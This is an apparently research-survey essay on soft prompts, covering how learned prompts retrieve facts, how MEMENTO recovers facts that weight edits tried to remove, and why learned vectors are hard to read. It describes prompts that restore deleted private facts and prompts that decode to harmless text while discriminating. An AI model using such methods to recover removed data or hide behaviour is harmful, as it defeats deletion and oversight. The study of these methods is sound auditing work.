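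But how well prompt edits do when judged by behaviour depends on which behaviour is tested. On direct questions, a prompt edit can do as well as any weight edit. Under sustained argument, the text prompts of Slocum and colleagues often failed, which seems to fit the sceptic's prediction that the model will fall back on the old fact if it is still there. AlphaEdit, which changes the weights, failed too, so changing the weights is not enough to pass. Looking inside the model doesn't settle the comparison either, because the ordinary truth classifier accepted the prompted falsehoods and the stricter one rejected most of them.

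The disagreement is partly about what has been edited. RECIPE edits a system made of a model, a store of prompts and a gate. The system's answers about the Eiffel Tower change, but the model's weights do not. "Edit" is a fair description for a company that controls every input to its own service, since the company cares about the system as a whole. But the sceptic is right if the goal is to delete private information before publishing the weights, because a prompt edit leaves the weights unchanged.

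## Whether a learned prompt adds knowledge or reaches what is stored

If one prompt can mask a fact that the weights still hold, another might bring out facts that a model holds but fails to state. Qin and Eisner (2021), in *Learning How to Ask*, trained soft prompts for this purpose on BERT and similar fill-in-the-blank models. Each prompt was for one relation, such as a person's year of death. It surrounded the person's name with trainable vectors and left a blank for the year, which the frozen model had to fill. Each relation had up to 29 prompts, and the system learned how much weight to give each one's prediction.

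T-REx is a set of Wikidata facts covering 41 relations. On T-REx pairs kept out of prompt training, BERT-base got 34.1% of answers right with existing text prompts. Tuning the vectors of those prompts raised the score to 48.8%. With BERT-large, tuning raised the score from 39.4% to 51.0%.

Qin and Eisner then replaced every word of the starting prompts with a random vector. On BERT-base, these prompts scored 0.7% before training and 47.3% after, nearly as high as the prompts that had started as text. So the gain does not depend on good starting words. Qin and Eisner concluded that earlier work had underestimated how much factual knowledge the models store, and that this knowledge is easy to elicit. But only the prompt was random. The model was still fully pretrained, so the experiment doesn't show whether the extra answers came from the model or from regularities in the training pairs.

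### Three explanations for a right answer

Suppose a weight edit makes a model answer that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, and a learned prompt then makes it answer "Paris" again. The prompt may have done one or more of the following.

| What the prompt did | In the example | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied the answer | The vectors themselves favour "Paris" | Ask about facts that training left out, and train the same kind of prompt on a model that cannot know them |
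| Made a stored answer easier to retrieve | The vectors help the model use what it learned in pretraining | Look for success on new facts that vanishes when the model is ignorant of them |
| Taught the answer format | The model already wrote "a city on the Seine, Paris" and now starts with "Paris" | Score the content and the form of the answer separately |

A model cannot have stored a fact if its weights are random or its training data is older than the fact. Whatever a learned prompt achieves on such a model must come from the prompt's own training. Genewein and colleagues found that soft prompts made untrained transformers predict coin flips well, so a prompt's success does not by itself show that it reached something the model had stored.

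A prompt like RECIPE's fairly clearly adds knowledge, because the model has not stored the claim that the tower is in Rome. It is harder to tell when a prompt produces a true answer, because the model may have learned that answer in pretraining.

### What a prompt can guess

A learned prompt may still supply the answer when it is tested on new facts, because facts of the same relation often share answers. Learning where Dante was born wouldn't by itself help a prompt answer where John Donne was born, but some of Qin and Eisner's relations had as few as six different answers, so a prompt could learn which ones are common.

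They therefore ran a second test in which no answer in the test set appeared in training. Tuning raised BERT-base from 18.9% to 23.0% and BERT-large from 23.8% to 27.0%. These gains are about a quarter of those in the main test, but it would be wrong to attribute the whole difference to guessing. A prompt that has learned to favour the training answers is at a disadvantage when none of them is correct, so this test may underestimate how much the prompt helps retrieval.

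*Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (Zhong, Friedman and Chen, 2021) measured how many test facts could be guessed from patterns in the training facts, using two simple classifiers and no language model. One classifier always gave the most common answer for the relation and got 17.3% of the test facts right. The other also used the words in the subject's name and got 24.6%. It learned, for instance, that BMW makes the BMW M Coupe, and that anything with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA.

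OptiPrompt, which learns soft prompts, scored 48.6% with BERT-base, compared with 42.2% for the best earlier prompts made of ordinary tokens. As a control, OptiPrompt was also trained on a BERT with random weights, to test how much a prompt could learn without a model that stores facts. It still got some facts right, mostly but not entirely by always giving the relation's most common answer.

Zhong and colleagues then labelled a test fact "easy" if it could be predicted by the second classifier or by a partly or fully randomised BERT fine-tuned on the training facts. They labelled the rest "hard".

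| Prompt | Easy facts (10,546) | Hard facts (23,493) |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| Optimised ordinary tokens (AutoPrompt) | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| Soft prompt (OptiPrompt) | 75.6% | 33.0% |

OptiPrompt beat handwritten prompts by 34.1 points on easy facts and 8.7 on hard ones. Soft prompts therefore seem both to learn the distribution of answers and to help the model recall particular facts. Zhong and colleagues note that some hard facts may also be predictable from training data in ways their classifiers missed, so the 8.7 points may not come entirely from recall.

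Guessing almost never works for two relations, "capital" and "capital of", because nearly every subject has a different answer. The classifiers got at most 0.3% right on these. Handwritten prompts scored 68.0%, and OptiPrompt scored between 49.6% and 60.7%, depending on its length and starting point. Zhong and colleagues suspect that few prompts work well here and that gradient descent has trouble finding them. Two relations are weak evidence, but they show that a trained prompt can retrieve facts less accurately than a handwritten one.

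*Give Me the Facts!* (2023), a survey of this kind of testing, said it was still unclear whether optimised prompts score better because they add new knowledge to the model.

### Recovering answers that an edit replaced

Edited models offer a better test, because the experimenter knows what the model answered before the edit. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (Baser, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) introduces an audit based on this idea, called MEMENTO. If one prompt restores old answers across many edits, including edits not used to train it, the edits probably suppressed those answers without erasing them.

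They used GPT2-XL, GPT-J and the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B. Five editors changed facts from CounterFact in each model: MEMIT, AlphaEdit, and three methods called PRUNE, RECT and CoME, which limit or reshape the weight change in different ways. There were 1,000 facts for training and another 1,000 for testing. The edits to the test facts succeeded in 85% to 97% of cases. For each model and editor, Baser and colleagues trained a single soft prompt of 16 vectors, which went in front of every question. (They call it a prefix, but it consists of input embeddings only.)

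In one of their examples, an edit has changed an American football player's position from quarterback to midfielder. Let $\ell(o)$ be the average log-probability per token of the old answer, and $\ell(o^*)$ that of the new one. The loss has four terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ell(o) \;-\; \log\sigma\big(2\,\ell(o) - 2\,\ell(o^*) - 0.5\big) \;+\; 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{flu}} \;+\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{dist}},$$

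where $\sigma$ is the logistic function.

- The first term raises the probability of "quarterback".
- The second makes "quarterback" more likely than "midfielder". If their log-probabilities are $-1$ and $-3$, this term is about 0.03. With the values swapped, it is about 4.5.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{flu}}$ penalises changes to the model's predictions on ten generic sentences.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dist}}$ pulls the edited model's next-token probabilities towards those of the model before editing.

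The main score is the share of test facts for which the edited model, given the prompt, makes the same top prediction as the original model. A wrong answer therefore counts as recovered if the original model also gave it. MEMENTO restored the original prediction for 80.07% of test facts on average across the 15 combinations of model and editor, with a range of 72% to 86%. One Mask, an earlier method that switches off part of the edited weights, averaged 73.1%.

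The prompts also transferred between editors. When Baser and colleagues trained a prompt on one editor's changes and tested it on another's, recovery averaged 78.5%. The prompts therefore probably don't exploit a quirk of a single editing method, although the five methods are similar in that they all modify the same layers and share MEMIT's way of computing keys and values.

To choose the length, Baser and colleagues tried seven sizes on models edited with MEMIT.

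| Vectors in the prompt | GPT2-XL | GPT-J | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 54% | 57% |
| 2 | 73% | 71% | 70% |
| 4 | 71% | 68% | 77% |
| 8 | 75% | 77% | 85% |
| 16 | 79% | 80% | 84% |
| 32 | 76% | 77% | 82% |
| 64 | 77% | 72% | 58% |

A single vector restores more than half of the answers. It cannot hold a separate answer for each of 1,000 facts that were not in its training data, so it must have an effect that works for many facts at once. The drop at 64 vectors on Llama 3 suggests that a longer prompt can be harder to train, or can take too much attention from the question, which has only about nine tokens.

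A text version of the method, which searches for 16 ordinary tokens instead of 16 free vectors, restored 49.0% of the old predictions on average. Finding the tokens requires access to the weights, but anyone can then paste them in front of a question. A company that edits a model to remove private information therefore could not rely on blocking access to the embedding layer to protect that information.

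Baser and colleagues report no test with an untrained model and none in which training and test answers never overlap, so the prompt itself likely supplied some of the old answers by guessing. Guessing probably does not explain most of the result, though. In the experiments of Zhong and colleagues, three models that learned only from training facts could together predict 31% of the test facts, even though they were fitted to each relation. CounterFact may be easier to guess, but it would have to be much easier for guessing to reach 80%. The prompt also gets little information about the old answers from the pre-edit model through $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dist}}$. Without that term, recovery on the three MEMIT-edited models was 80.0%, 75.5% and 82.5%, compared with 79.0%, 80.0% and 84.0% with it.

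$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dist}}$ mainly protects the model's predictions on unrelated text. The prompt trained with all four terms raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by factors of 1.74, 1.97 and 1.07 on the three models. Without $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dist}}$, the factors were 7.31, 3.50 and 1.60. Even the best version makes predictions considerably worse on GPT2-XL and GPT-J, so an auditor would use it only for asking about facts.

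### Inside the edited model

Baser and colleagues also looked for the mechanism in models edited with MEMIT. At each edited layer, they measured the length of $\Delta W k$, where $\Delta W$ is the edit's change to the weight matrix and $k$ is the key at the subject's last token. This length measures how much the edit adds to the residual stream at that point. Adding the prompt reduced the total over the edited layers by 82% on GPT2-XL, 87% on GPT-J and 64% on Llama 3.

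Since the weights had not changed, the keys must have changed. With the prompt in front, the key at a word such as "Tower" no longer resembles the key the edit was built to match, so the edit contributes less.

The contribution fell by similar amounts for facts that the prompt restored and facts that it failed to restore, so the fall cannot by itself explain why the prompt succeeds. The fall may still be necessary, in which case something else determines whether the old answer returns once the edit is bypassed.

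A second measurement tracked the old answer's probability across layers with the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer to show which words are most probable at that stage. In the edited models, the old answer lost probability in the later layers. With the prompt, it gained probability at about the same depth as in the unedited model and ended up more probable than in that model. The prompt therefore does more than cancel the edit. Some overshoot is expected, because the loss directly depends on the old answer's probability and falls as that probability rises.

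Finally, they compared the activations of the edited and unedited models at the last token in the final layer. Without a prompt, the cosine similarity between the two was 0.80, 0.68 and 0.66 on the three models. When both received the same prompt, it rose to 0.993, 0.991 and 0.987. Giving both models the prompt is a sensible control, but any prompt that pulls activations strongly towards one point makes them more similar, whether or not it restores what the edit disturbed. A comparison with a prompt that pulls equally strongly but does not restore answers would help to distinguish these explanations.

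Baser and colleagues show that, for most of the test facts, some input makes the edited model give its old answer. They state that their analyses do not establish a causal mechanism, and that recovering an answer does not prove that the old knowledge survives intact in some particular internal representation.

### Better recall or better form

The prompts also helped unedited models. Baser and colleagues placed the same prompts before factual questions to the original three models, and another language model judged whether the answers were correct. Average accuracy rose from 35.8% to 55.1%. Every prompt improved accuracy on every model, with gains ranging from 1.7 points in one case on GPT2-XL to 29.1 in one on GPT-J. One Mask lowered accuracy in nearly every case.

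They read this as a sign that the models hold facts that ordinary prompting fails to reach. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) found independent evidence for this without using learned prompts. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could complete it, or answer a question about it, after reading the Wikipedia text that leads up to it. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four separate questions without that text, two of them in the reverse direction. For example, a model may correctly say that Oasis played its first concert at the Boardwalk club but fail to name Oasis when asked which band played its first concert there.

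GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models encoded 95% to 98% of 2,150 facts, but failed to recall 25% to 33% without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the models encoded but could not recall directly. So changing the input can recover stored facts that a plain question does not. These results do not transfer directly to GPT2-XL or GPT-J, because smaller models encode fewer facts.

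The prompts may have caused the rise on unedited models simply by teaching them what kind of answer to give. Erkan, Boll and colleagues (2026) use soft prompts for this purpose in *Soft-Prompt Tuning for Fair and Efficient LLM Benchmark Evaluation*. A model that knows the capital of Germany may write "It is Berlin" and score zero on a benchmark that expects "#### Berlin". They train ten vectors for 80 steps on about 640 examples, then run the benchmark with the vectors in front of each question.

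The study tracks two scores. Knowledge accuracy measures whether an answer is right, whatever its form. On multiple-choice tasks, the option the model assigns the highest probability counts as its answer, and on open tasks a judge model checks whether the correct answer appears anywhere in the response. Format accuracy measures only whether the answer has the right form. In a blog post with the same title as the study, Erkan explains that knowledge accuracy stayed flat during training while format accuracy rose to between 90% and 100%. That rise took about 40 steps on multiple-choice tasks and about 80 on open tasks. The full study covered seven models and seven datasets.

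So a soft prompt can greatly raise a benchmark score without improving recall. This finding applies to short training, however. Erkan and colleagues chose ten vectors and 80 steps because this was enough to teach the format but not new knowledge. MEMENTO trains 16 vectors for up to 1,000 steps, with eight facts per step, so its training could much more easily have effects beyond teaching the format.

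MEMENTO's results partly control for format because Baser and colleagues report both a judge's score and the share of answers that begin with the expected name. With the learned prompt, that share rose from 21.1% to 50.9%, a gain of 29.8 points, while the judged score rose by 19.3 points. Without the prompt, the models often gave the right answer later in the text or in other words, and the judged score was 14.7 points higher than the stricter one. With the prompt, the difference was only 4.2 points. About a third of the gain on the stricter score therefore seems to come from a change in the form of the answers.

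The remaining 19.3 points may also include some format learning, because many CounterFact questions are ambiguous. The judge's instructions include the unfinished sentence "Niboshi was created in", for which the reference answer is Japan. One continuation starts "the early 1990s", which is reasonable but counts as wrong. Another sentence, "Johannes Bugenhagen speaks", continues with "to the press after the meeting" instead of naming a language. A prompt trained on 1,000 such questions can teach a model that "created in" should be followed by a country and "speaks" by a language, even though the model may already have known both facts. Three worked examples in ordinary text, which Erkan and colleagues use as a baseline, might teach the same format, but Baser and colleagues compared their prompt only with One Mask and with no prompt.

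The format explanation is much weaker for edited models. "Midfielder" and "quarterback" both fit the format, so learning to answer with a position would not explain a switch from one to the other. Retrieval therefore better explains most of the 80% recovery, while the gain on unedited models is probably a mixture of retrieval, format and some guessing.

Two results are hard to reconcile unless the tests differed in their facts or their scoring. On unedited Llama 3, the prompt trained on MEMIT's edits raised the share of answers beginning with the expected name from 29.1% to 71.8%, so it changed how the answer starts for at least 42.7% of the facts. On the edited model, however, the corresponding prompt reproduced the unprompted pre-edit prediction for 84% of test facts, even though the two models behave almost identically internally when both have the prompt.

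### Prompt length as a measure of distance

So far, a prompt has either reached an answer or not. Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, proposes to measure how far away a behaviour is by the number of vectors needed to produce it. For a model $M$, a task distribution $D$ and a loss threshold $T$, the conditional distance is

$$C(M, D, T) = \min\{\,n : L(M, D, n) \le T\,\},$$

where $L(M, D, n)$ is the loss with the best prompt of $n$ vectors. If no threshold suggests itself, Nordby looks for the point of saturation, beyond which another vector makes no meaningful difference.

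Soft prompts can be used to find out what a model could do, including things that would worry developers. A model may have an ability even if no handwritten prompt brings it out. Nordby argues that soft prompts search more thoroughly because the optimiser can follow gradients through the whole model. He also prefers them to LoRA because an adapter changes how the model works internally and may add new abilities. Soft prompts are less likely to do so, but they still can, as the experiment with the random-weight BERT showed.

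He tested the measure mostly on small language models from the Pythia family, with 70 to 410 million parameters. Repeating a single token was close by this measure, as one vector cut the largest model's loss from 19.8 to 0.16 and four cut it almost to zero. Repeating a nine-token phrase took 64 vectors to reach a similar loss. Predicting chess moves was much farther away. The 70-million-parameter model's loss fell from 2.99 to 0.99 with 512 vectors and then stopped improving, while the 160-million-parameter model's loss was still falling slightly at 1,024.

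The chess result also shows that a low loss needs interpreting, because even the best prompted model had trouble producing legal moves. Nordby suggests that the vectors had combined many small mechanisms that improve surface features, such as move notation. In the terms used above, the prompt had taught the model much of the format of chess but little about how to play it.

Another experiment resembles the recovery of edited facts. A version of TinyLlama trained for chat had become slightly worse at predicting ordinary web text, with a loss of 2.334 compared with 2.310 for the original. A prompt of 64 vectors lowered the chat model's loss to 2.294, below the original's loss without a prompt. Nordby also trained a prompt for the original model, which lowered its loss to 2.285. Some of the chat model's improvement therefore came from adapting to the test data, and a small effect of the chat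 training remained.

MEMENTO's length table can serve as a rough measure of this kind, using recovery instead of loss. Restoring 70% of old predictions takes two vectors in all three models. Restoring 75% takes four in Llama 3 and eight in the others. Restoring 80% takes eight in Llama 3 and 16 in GPT-J, while GPT2-XL does not reach 80% at any length in the table. The measure therefore depends heavily on the threshold. It also requires new facts to be informative about knowledge. For a single fact, one vector that makes "Rome" likely would give a distance of 1, even though the model never learned that the tower was there.

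When no prompt works, the model may lack the ability or the fact, or the search may have failed. Nordby notes that training is sensitive to its settings, that the best settings can change with the task and the length of the prompt, and that long prompts take longer to converge. On a task of finding a path across a small grid, his largest model did better with 16 vectors than with 64, and he suspects that training stopped too early. The ability may also depend on the form of the input. Nordby suggests that a model might know something about chess, but not in the notation he chose.

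The same doubt applies to the one-fifth of old predictions that MEMENTO did not restore, which may be gone or might be reachable with a different prompt. On GPT2-XL edited with CoME, One Mask restored 83% and MEMENTO 77%, so at least some of what the prompt missed was still recoverable from the weights. An auditor can prove that an edit left a deleted phone number reachable by restoring it, but a failed attempt rules out only the prompts that the search found.

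## Whether the learned vectors themselves can be read

Nobody can tell what a soft prompt does by looking at its 65,536 numbers. If learned prompts followed a model's concepts in the simplest way, a prompt trained for a concept would lie near the embeddings of that concept's words. A prompt that makes the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome would then lie near "Rome" or "Italy", and anyone could read it by looking up the closest words.

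Nearest-token decoding replaces each vector in the prompt with the vocabulary entry whose embedding is closest, as measured by distance, cosine similarity or dot product. Suppose a model has three words with two-number embeddings: "Rome" at $(4, 1)$, "Paris" at $(1, 4)$ and "cheese" at $(-3, 1)$. A soft vector at $(3, 2)$ has dot products of 14, 11 and $-7$ with them. The largest is with "Rome", so the vector decodes to "Rome".

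The decoding discards a lot of information. In this example, a vector decodes to "Rome" whenever its first coordinate is positive and larger than its second. The vectors $(5, 4.9)$ and $(100, -100)$ therefore also decode to "Rome", although the frozen layers may produce very different outputs from them.

### Prompts that decode to the wrong text

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, tested how far the decoded text can stray from what a prompt does. They trained soft prompts for GPT-2 Large on five classification tasks, and added a term to the loss that pulls the prompt towards the embeddings of a chosen text $t$:

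$$\mathcal{L}'(P) = \mathcal{L}(P) + \gamma\,\frac{\|P - E(t)\|^2}{m},$$

where $m$ is the number of vectors and $\gamma = 0.01$. They used 62 texts that had nothing to do with the tasks. Of these, 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were passages from a large text corpus, including a line of computer code. Training started from the embeddings of the chosen text. The table compares these prompts with prompts of the same length trained without the pull. In the last column, 100 means that the prompt decodes to exactly the words of the chosen text.

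| Task | Accuracy without the pull | Accuracy with the pull | Word overlap with the chosen text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two classes | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1 |
| Film reviews, five classes | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2 |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4 |
| Subjective or objective text | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9 |
| Type of answer a question needs | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1 |

A prompt that decodes to computer code can sort film reviews nearly as well as an unconstrained one. Pulling the prompt towards a correct description of its task reduced accuracy about as much as pulling it towards an unrelated text. The loss was smaller in larger models, falling from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest on the two-class film reviews.

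When the decoded text was slightly off, the wrong word was sometimes related to the task. One film-review prompt should have decoded to a sentence ending in "passive sheep" but ended in "terrible sheep". A news-topic prompt contained the word "Category". But "GoPro" also appeared in a film-review prompt.

Ordinary training has no such pull, so the experiment proves that the decoded text can be wrong but doesn't measure how often. Khashabi and colleagues report that ordinary prompts also decode to seemingly irrelevant words. They give two reasons why misleading prompts are so easy to find. First, infinitely many vectors decode to the same word, as in the "Rome" example. Second, the prompt enters below the first layer, so every layer of the network can help turn small differences between those vectors into different outputs. They warn that someone could exploit this by selling a prompt for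 ranking job applicants that decodes to a harmless description but discriminates against a minority.

Without a pull toward words, soft prompts may not stay near them. *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature* (Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues, 2023) found that soft prompts occupy regions of the embedding space distinct from those containing natural language, and argued that comparing them directly with text may therefore mislead. This is compatible with the earlier result that working prompts exist close to any text, because unconstrained training can still end up elsewhere. The nearest word to a distant vector may have little to do with it. A 2026 thesis from ETH Zurich and a 2026 study of soft-prompt distillation also failed to get readable words from their learned vectors.

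### Strawberries and sombreros

Models that link text with images show the same looseness. In *Wayward Concepts in Multimodal Models*, Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2025) studied one model that generates images from text, one that finds objects in images and one that classifies images. In each model, they trained a new word embedding for every combination of 40 visual concepts, ten starting anchor words and four limits on how far the vector could move, for a total of 4,800 embeddings.

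The limits on the trained vector's distance from the anchor were $0.1D$, $0.2D$, $0.5D$ and $D$, where $D$ is the distance from the anchor to the nearest other word. At $0.5D$, the anchor is still the nearest word, because every other word is at least $D$ from the anchor and therefore at least $0.5D$ from the trained vector. Performance had already levelled off at this limit. Unrelated anchors worked as well as the concept's own name, so a vector next to "strawberry" could make the image generator Stable Diffusion draw a sombrero.

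Trabucco and colleagues also fitted linear maps between the models' embedding spaces. Embeddings of ordinary words worked nearly as well after being mapped into another model's space, but the trained vectors lost much of their effect. The trained vectors therefore seem to depend more on details of one model than on a meaning the models share. Trabucco and colleagues compare them to adversarial attacks, small changes to an input computed to make a model produce a mistake.

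The effect looked more orderly inside Stable Diffusion's text encoder. With only the encoder's early layers, the model drew strawberries. Over the later layers, the internal representation moved from the anchor towards the trained concept, and with all 24 layers the model drew a sombrero. Training partly guarantees this, because the image generator receives only the encoder's output and the loss rewards the right image. But the result shows that a vector can decode to the wrong word and still lead to a representation of the right concept.

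### Getting a description from the model

Since the layers above the input determine what a vector does, another way to interpret a prompt is to let those layers process it first. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, do this with a method called InSPEcT:

1. Run the frozen model on the soft prompt and record the residual stream at the prompt's positions in one layer.
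2. Write a second text that describes several other tasks and lists their class labels, and end it with placeholder tokens.
3. Run the model on this text, replace the activations at the placeholders with the recorded ones, and let the model continue.

For one prompt trained on news topics, Llama 2 continued with "Sports? Technology? Business? World?" Ramati and colleagues scored such descriptions by their word overlap with reference descriptions and by the share of class labels they contained. The best descriptions had an overlap of 0.8 to 0.9 out of 1 and named every class. Longer prompts and prompts with higher task accuracy produced better descriptions.

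However, these scores could be high simply because training makes the label words more probable. The prompt's activations might then bring "positive" and "negative" into almost any continuation. A prompt that makes "Rome" likely would also seem to be about Rome by this test.

A second check used a dataset of sentence pairs in which certain words hint at the answer. For example, "outside" tends to appear when one sentence follows from the other. Such words became more common in the descriptions as training went on. When a description contained one, the model tended to predict the class associated with that word too often. When it didn't, the bias was about zero on average. This is better evidence than word overlap because it links the description to mistakes in the model's predictions, but it is still a correlation. Ramati and colleagues suggest testing for causation by changing the description,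 converting it back into a soft prompt and measuring the effect on the task, but they did not run this test.

### Putting the description to work

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) test descriptions of learned vectors by intervention in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They start from a method in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), a position paper by three of the same researchers. They add a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B-IT, a 4-billion-parameter model from Google, and train only its embedding. The word appears in requests of the form "Give me a ___ answer", so it works like a one-vector soft prompt in the middle of a text. For each property, such as brevity or flattery, the training set contains 2,100 responses with that property.

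They then ask the model for synonyms of the new word, or ask it twelve open questions about what the word means. A second model condenses the answers to those questions into a longer description. To check a description, they put it into the request in place of the new word and measure

$$\frac{\text{score with the description} - \text{ordinary score}}{\text{score of the training examples} - \text{ordinary score}}.$$

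A result of 100% means the description changes the responses as much as the training examples would require. The table's second column lists the existing word whose embedding was the starting point.

| Trained property | Starting word | Synonyms the model gave | New word | Long description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | accurate | detailed, extensive, lengthy, prolific | 36% | 39% |
| Short answers | accurate | exact, precise, accurate, identical | 105% | 110% |
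| One sentence | accurate | statement, declaration, record, text | 98% | 98% |
| Frequent use of "like" | single | solitary, lone, isolated, single | 103% | 32% |
| Flattery | single | unmatched, unrivaled, uncommon, unique | 103% | 100% |
| Refusal | single | ineffective, unproductive, inefficient, nonfunctional | 95% | 76% |
| Wrong answers | single | small, tiny, little, mini | 103% | 127% |

On average, the new word scored 92%, the long description 83% and the first synonym only 25%. Some synonyms fit the starting word better than the trained property. For example, "solitary" and "lone" are synonyms for "single" but have nothing to do with using "like" often. The model's answers may partly reflect where the vector started. Training does move the vectors, though, and Hewitt and colleagues report that it can make them unusually long.

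A description can also pass this test without making sense to people. One synonym for the one-sentence word was "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which closes 65% of the gap. The same request cut the median response of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words "machine-only synonyms".

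A high score does not guarantee an accurate description either. The long description for wrong answers called for random strings of characters, refusals and misspellings. These are much cruder than what the word was trained to produce, which may explain the 127%. The test shows that a description and a vector have similar effects on the output, but they could produce those effects in different ways inside the model.

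### Learning a vector from definitions

*Concept Tokens* (Sastre and Rosá, 2026) works in the opposite direction, from a description to a vector. Sastre and Rosá replace every mention of a term in a set of definitions with a new token, then train the token's embedding to predict the surrounding text while keeping Llama 3.1 8B frozen. To check whether the embedding has captured the concept, they put the token in an instruction and test whether asserting and negating it have opposite effects.

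One token came from definitions of "hallucinations", the false statements that language models make up. On 1,000 quiz questions, the model made up an answer 28.7% of the time without any instruction. Telling it to generate the token raised this to 31.2%, and telling it not to lowered it to 21.9%. The second instruction also reduced correct answers from 25.1% to 17.6%, because the model declined to answer more often.

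Another token was for "recasting", in which a teacher repeats a learner's sentence in corrected form. With the token in its instructions, the model recast 62.3% of sentences that contained errors, compared with 16.7% when the instructions used the word "recasting" and 94.0% when they included the full definitions. At least for this model, the learned vector worked better than the concept's own name, which is another reason not to expect learned vectors to be close to the vector for the obvious word.

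The last experiment was qualitative and used ten prompts per token. A token trained on the Wikipedia article about the Eiffel Tower let the model answer questions about the tower and use it in analogies. Another token was trained on a 35-page article about the "Austral Tower", an invented landmark in Montevideo. The model treated it as a famous tower linked to that city, but often got its names, dates and height wrong. Sastre and Rosá conclude that such a token can activate a concept the model already has but is unreliable for storing new facts. RECIPE's prompts did carry new facts, but each used three vectors for a single fact. Sastre and Rosá leave open how the learned embeddings relate to those of ordinary words and how they affect the model's activations.

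### Similar vectors and similar neurons

The distances between soft prompts can reflect how similar their tasks are, even if the individual vectors don't correspond to words. In *SPoT*, Vu, Lester and colleagues (2021) trained prompts for 26 tasks on a T5 model and compared them by cosine similarity. Prompts for similar tasks formed clusters, with sentiment tasks in one group and several question-answering tasks in another.

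Similarity was less useful for predicting whether a prompt for one task would be a good starting point for training on another. Across 160 pairs of tasks, it correlated significantly with the benefit of starting from the other task's prompt for only four of the ten target tasks. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, starting from one prompt reduced errors by 19% although its similarity was only 0.4.

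Su, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing*, compared the vectors of prompts and also the neurons that the prompts activate. A neuron here is one of the hidden units of an MLP, and it counts as active if its value is above zero. If $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the sets of neurons that two prompts activate, their overlap is

$$\frac{|A_1 \cap A_2|}{\sqrt{|A_1|\,|A_2|}}.$$

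If one prompt activates neurons 1 to 4 and another activates neurons 3 to 6, they share two neurons, so the overlap is $2/4 = 0.5$. Su and colleagues measured this overlap in the top three layers, at the position where the model produces its answer.

Su and colleagues then used prompts trained for one task on other tasks, without further training. On RoBERTa-large, a fill-in-the-blank model, neuron overlap had a rank correlation of 0.497 with performance, and the best measure of vector similarity had 0.447. On the 11-billion-parameter T5, the figures were 0.369 and 0.335. Both differences are small. Su and colleagues suspect that large models have many redundant neurons, so two prompts can do the same task with different neurons. When they counted only neurons that stayed active across three training runs, the correlation on T5 rose to 0.463. *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based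 Language Models* (2022) reports that leaving out neurons that are not specific to a task brought a similar improvement, from 0.53 to 0.71.

The two measures diverged more clearly when Su and colleagues moved prompts between models. They trained a small network to convert RoBERTa prompts into T5 prompts. When they trained it to produce prompts close to T5's own prompt for one task, the converted prompts worked on that task but did no better than random prompts on most others. When they trained it on task performance instead, the converted prompts also worked on related tasks. For example, after the network was trained on one dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, its prompts scored 88.2% on a second such dataset, where random prompts scored 31.9%.

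The vectors of these successful prompts were no closer to T5's own prompts than those of the converted prompts for unrelated tasks, which mostly failed. The average cosine similarity was 0.027 for related tasks and 0.041 for unrelated ones. Neuron overlap was in the expected order, at 0.71 for the training task, 0.57 for related tasks and 0.53 for unrelated ones, although the last two are close.

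Neuron overlap is more direct evidence of how a prompt works than the distance between vectors, because a prompt can affect the answer only through the activations it causes. Two prompts that cause the same activations at the words of the question will produce the same answer, however different their vectors are. Nearby vectors can still produce different outputs, as when vectors close to "strawberry" produce either a strawberry or a sombrero.

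Su and colleagues' measure of overlap is still coarse. It ignores how strongly a neuron fires, and the input contains no question. The top layers are also close to the output, so prompts for tasks with the same answer words might share neurons there just because of those words. *Unnatural language processing* (2023) measures overlap on factual questions, counting a neuron as active for a prompt if its value is above zero for more than 20% of the subjects asked about. Neither measure involves a concept direction. But prompts with dissimilar vectors can activate many of the same neurons, so prompts could still have orderly effects inside the network even though attempts to read their vectors have failed.

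## Whether the activation shifts follow concept directions

Counting shared neurons can show that two prompts have similar effects inside a model, but not what those effects are. A more direct test compares the activation shift a prompt causes with a concept direction.

### Measuring the shift

For a given token and layer, the shift $\Delta h$ is the activation with the prompt minus the activation without it. Its cosine similarity with a direction $v$ is

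$$\cos(\Delta h, v) = \frac{\Delta h \cdot v}{\|\Delta h\|\,\|v\|}.$$

Both activations must belong to the same token, such as "Tower", even though a sixteen-vector prompt moves that token sixteen positions later. The concept direction must come from the same layer as the activations, because layers can represent the same concept differently.

The squared cosine is the share of the shift's squared length that lies along $v$. In the two-coordinate example at the start, the direction for truth was $(3, 0)$. A shift of $(3, 4)$ has a cosine of 0.6 with it, so 36% of its squared length lies along the direction. But this shift moves the activation 3 units towards truth, exactly as far as adding the steering vector would. Because a shift with a modest cosine can still move the activation as far as steering does, an experimenter should also report the distance moved along the direction, $\Delta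 h \cdot v / \|v\|$.

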